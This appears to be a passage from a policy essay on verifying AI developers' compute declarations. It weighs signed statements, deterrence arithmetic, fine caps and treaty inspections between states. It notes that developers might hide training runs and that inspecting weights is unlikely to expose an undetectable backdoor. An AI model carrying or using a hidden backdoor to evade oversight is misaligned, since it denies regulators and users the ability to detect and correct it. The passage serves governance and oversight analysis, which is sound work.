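A regulator might reply that it doesn't need proof. Tax authorities cannot observe every cash payment, yet most companies file roughly accurate returns because they fear the consequences of filing false ones. On this view, a signature is useful because it ties a specific claim to a signer who can be punished for lying.

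This is the strongest objection to the two-worlds argument, and it is largely right about ordinary companies. The signature is the same in both worlds, but the dishonest one also contains evidence of a run on 30 trillion tokens, such as electricity bills, internal messages and engineers' memories. If any of this comes to light, the signed declaration shows what the company said and when. A company that had only told reporters it used "about ten trillion tokens" could blame rounding or a different way of counting.

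Fear of punishment can also make a signature evidence of honesty, without any contribution from the policy checker. If it deters nine in ten would-be liars from signing, then q is 0.1, and a valid signature multiplies the odds of honesty by ten.

Ansari argues for a similar standard for hardware. Protection against companies and well-funded private groups only has to make cheating more expensive than complying. Protection against states, which could break into individual chips, should ensure that an attack leaves evidence.

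The regulator also doesn't always have to prove the underlying violation. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as in nuclear non-proliferation. A developer that refused to sign a monthly declaration would then be violating the agreement, regardless of how it had used its chips.

A penalty deters a signer who weighs costs and benefits only if the penalty times the chance of exposure exceeds the gain from lying. If hiding a training run is worth €100 million to a developer and one in five such lies is exposed, the penalty must be more than €500 million. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover reaches that level only for companies with turnover above about €17 billion. At the same odds, California's maximum of $1 million per violation would deter only lies worth less than $200,000.

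The penalty for a false declaration may be far too small to deter a developer that expects a hidden training run to give it a lasting lead over its competitors. It also has no effect on a signer with nothing to lose, such as a front company that owns no assets and closes when an investigation begins. Regulators could require a deposit, or make the parent company sign too.

Governments mostly can't be fined. A state that breaks a treaty mainly risks that the others will respond, for instance by resuming their own training. Baker and colleagues observe that a state could be at a disadvantage if it alone holds back, so the others need evidence of a violation early enough to act on it. If a defector brings out the real logs three years after a false statement was signed, that evidence would come too late. Agreements between rival states therefore depend much more on chip counts, sensors and inspections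 than domestic rules do.

Deterrence is also weak when nobody could prove the lie. If a developer trained on 30 trillion tokens but declared 10 trillion, a court can test that statement. But a developer that labelled a doubtful project as safety research can say it made a reasonable judgement. Examining a model's weights is unlikely to expose an undetectable backdoor, so the threat of punishment for planting one depends on someone leaking the backdoor key or catching the developer using it.
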